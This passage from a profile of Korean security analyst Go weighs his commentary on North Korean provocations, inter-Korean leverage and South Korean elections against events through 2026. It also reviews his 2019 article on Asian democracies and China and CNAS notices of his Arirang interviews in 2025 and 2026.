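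The Asia Business Daily reported that within three weeks of the interview North Korea had launched a reconnaissance satellite and put troops and heavy weapons into its border guard posts. These were real military moves, but they arose from a dispute over the satellite and a 2018 military agreement, not from leaflets. North Korea did retaliate for leaflets in 2024 by sending balloons full of rubbish, a response well short of an attack.

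Events have mostly supported Go's view on leaflets, but they can't show how dangerous the rare serious threat is. According to an article in Responsible Statecraft, Pyongyang believes Seoul is more averse to casualties and might gamble on the South backing down first in a limited clash, despite the Yoon government's doctrine of immediate and forceful retaliation.

In January 2024, three months before South Korea's general election, Go told the Korea Times that North Korea's new round of provocations was meant to divide the South and raise tension, to gain leverage in relations between the two Koreas. He did not think the North was trying to sway the vote directly. Six months earlier, he had similarly described weapons tests as an attempt to build bargaining power, so this looks like a settled view.

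Days before the interview, Kim had declared the South a hostile state. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, regarded this as a major shift that the regime had long prepared and had now made official policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Analysis by 5 Experts*. The difference from Go's reading matters because leverage over Seoul is much more useful to a government that means to bargain with Seoul one day than to one that has given up on bargaining.

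The liberal opposition won the election in April 2024, but the result does not show what Pyongyang had intended. Go had added in January that the North seemed to like "neither South Korea's ruling conservative party nor the liberal main opposition party", and the change of government in 2025 was a better test of that view. The Constitutional Court removed the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over his declaration of martial law, and voters replaced him with Lee, a liberal, as the Human Rights Foundation's *The Way of Kim Jong Un* recounts. Lee halted propaganda broadcasts to the North. Pyongyang has consistently ignored Seoul's approaches, according to ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026* (2026).

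Kim and Park (2026) reported in *Lee Jae Myung names new unification, foreign ministers amid North Korea deadlock* that Lee nominated new unification and foreign ministers and a new intelligence chief on 23 November 2026, while inter-Korean ties were still stuck. Go's remark about the two parties has held up better than any of his other checkable statements.

Go's point about leverage has held up less well. If North Korea was building up bargaining power against the South, it has not yet used that power in negotiations, and so far the record fits Lim's reading better. Some officials in Seoul still hold a view closer to Go's. According to *North Korean ‘shows of force’ are a ‘signal’ to South* (Kim, 2026), Chung Dong-young, then unification minister, told lawmakers on 11 November 2026 that missile launches were a "kind of signal" about openness to talks. Lee nominated Chung's successor twelve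 days later.

### Asia's democracies and China

Go has written one article for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world. He wrote it in September 2019 with Shafqat Munir, a security researcher in Dhaka, and Ambika Vishwanath, who co-founded a consultancy in Mumbai. The article, which does not mention North Korea, came out of a project on multilateral cooperation by the Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation, and the Munich Security Conference, whose young leaders' programme Go had joined.

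The three argue that the United States was withdrawing from Asia just as China was challenging its neighbours' territory and the region's liberal economic order. They conclude that Asia's democracies should work together more closely, but without presenting this as a campaign against China, because confrontation would be counterproductive. The full text, which the Inquirer reprinted as *Asia’s multilateral balancing act* (2019), applies this argument to two cases.

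One is the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The paper raises concerns about debt, labour standards and favouritism towards Chinese investors, but still recommends that governments join and try to improve the scheme from within. It does not explain how a government that depends on Chinese loans would gain the bargaining power to do this.

The other is the CPTPP, the trade agreement that eleven Pacific countries concluded after Trump pulled out of its predecessor. Go and his two co-authors wanted South Korea and India to join, so that smaller economies would have a counterweight to Chinese initiatives and some protection from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. The United Kingdom became the first new member in December 2024. It is impossible to tell which of these ideas began with Go, though he put his name to all of them.

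### Arirang interviews in 2025 and 2026

CNAS has posted notices of at least 13 interviews that Go gave Arirang between 25 June 2025 and 6 January 2026. Each notice contains a short introduction to the programme and a link to the video, but no quotations from Go, so the claims and predictions in the notices are not evidence of his views.

The notices also describe Go differently from earlier coverage. NK News, the Washington Times and the Korea Times all identified him with Asan, and CNAS's *S. Korea, U.S. to Maintain Close Coordination on N. Korea* (2021) gave both his CNAS and Asan titles. The 2025 and 2026 notices that give a title call him an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. None mentions INSS, although he was directing a research centre there in January 2025. CNAS has an obvious reason to prefer its own title on its website, and Arirang may have used another on air. Still, a reader of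 these notices would take Go for an analyst at an American think tank and would not learn of his post at an institute affiliated with South Korean intelligence.

On 3 September 2025 Go discussed the military parade in Beijing at which Kim Jong Un stood beside the Chinese and Russian leaders, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The phrase "rare unity" comes from the headline of CNAS's *Leaders of N. Korea, China and Russia Show Rare Unity* (2025), and Go may or may not have agreed with it. Kim Heung-kyu, who heads South Korea's national diplomatic academy, sees rivalry among the three. Commenting on a later visit by Kim Jong Un to China, he told the Segye Ilbo in November 2026 that Beijing wanted to limit North Korea's alliance with Russia and increase its own influence over Pyongyang.

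The interview of 5 November 2025 covered South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines and the chances of American contact with North Korea. The introduction to CNAS's *Seoul, Washington Formalize Nuclear Sub Talks* (2025) mentions a possible turning point in talks "as early as March next year", but none came in March 2026. According to ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026), Trump claimed in August that Kim had answered a message from him, and Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, denied that the two had communicated. The failed forecast should not count against Go unless he endorsed it in the recording.

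Two of the December programmes covered subjects close to his research. CNAS's *North Korea in Motion* (2025) lists cyber theft and the dispatch of thousands of North Korean workers to Russian drone factories, and its *North Korea and Russia's Deepening Axis* (2025) covers troops and munitions sent to Russia.

The most recent interview found dates from 6 January 2026, after North Korea tested a hypersonic missile on the day President Lee began a state visit to China. CNAS's *North Korea Launches Hypersonic Missiles in Show of Force* (2026) calls the timing "no coincidence" in its introduction. Go might well agree, since he has often described weapons tests as a way to gain leverage, but the notice does not quote him on the timing.
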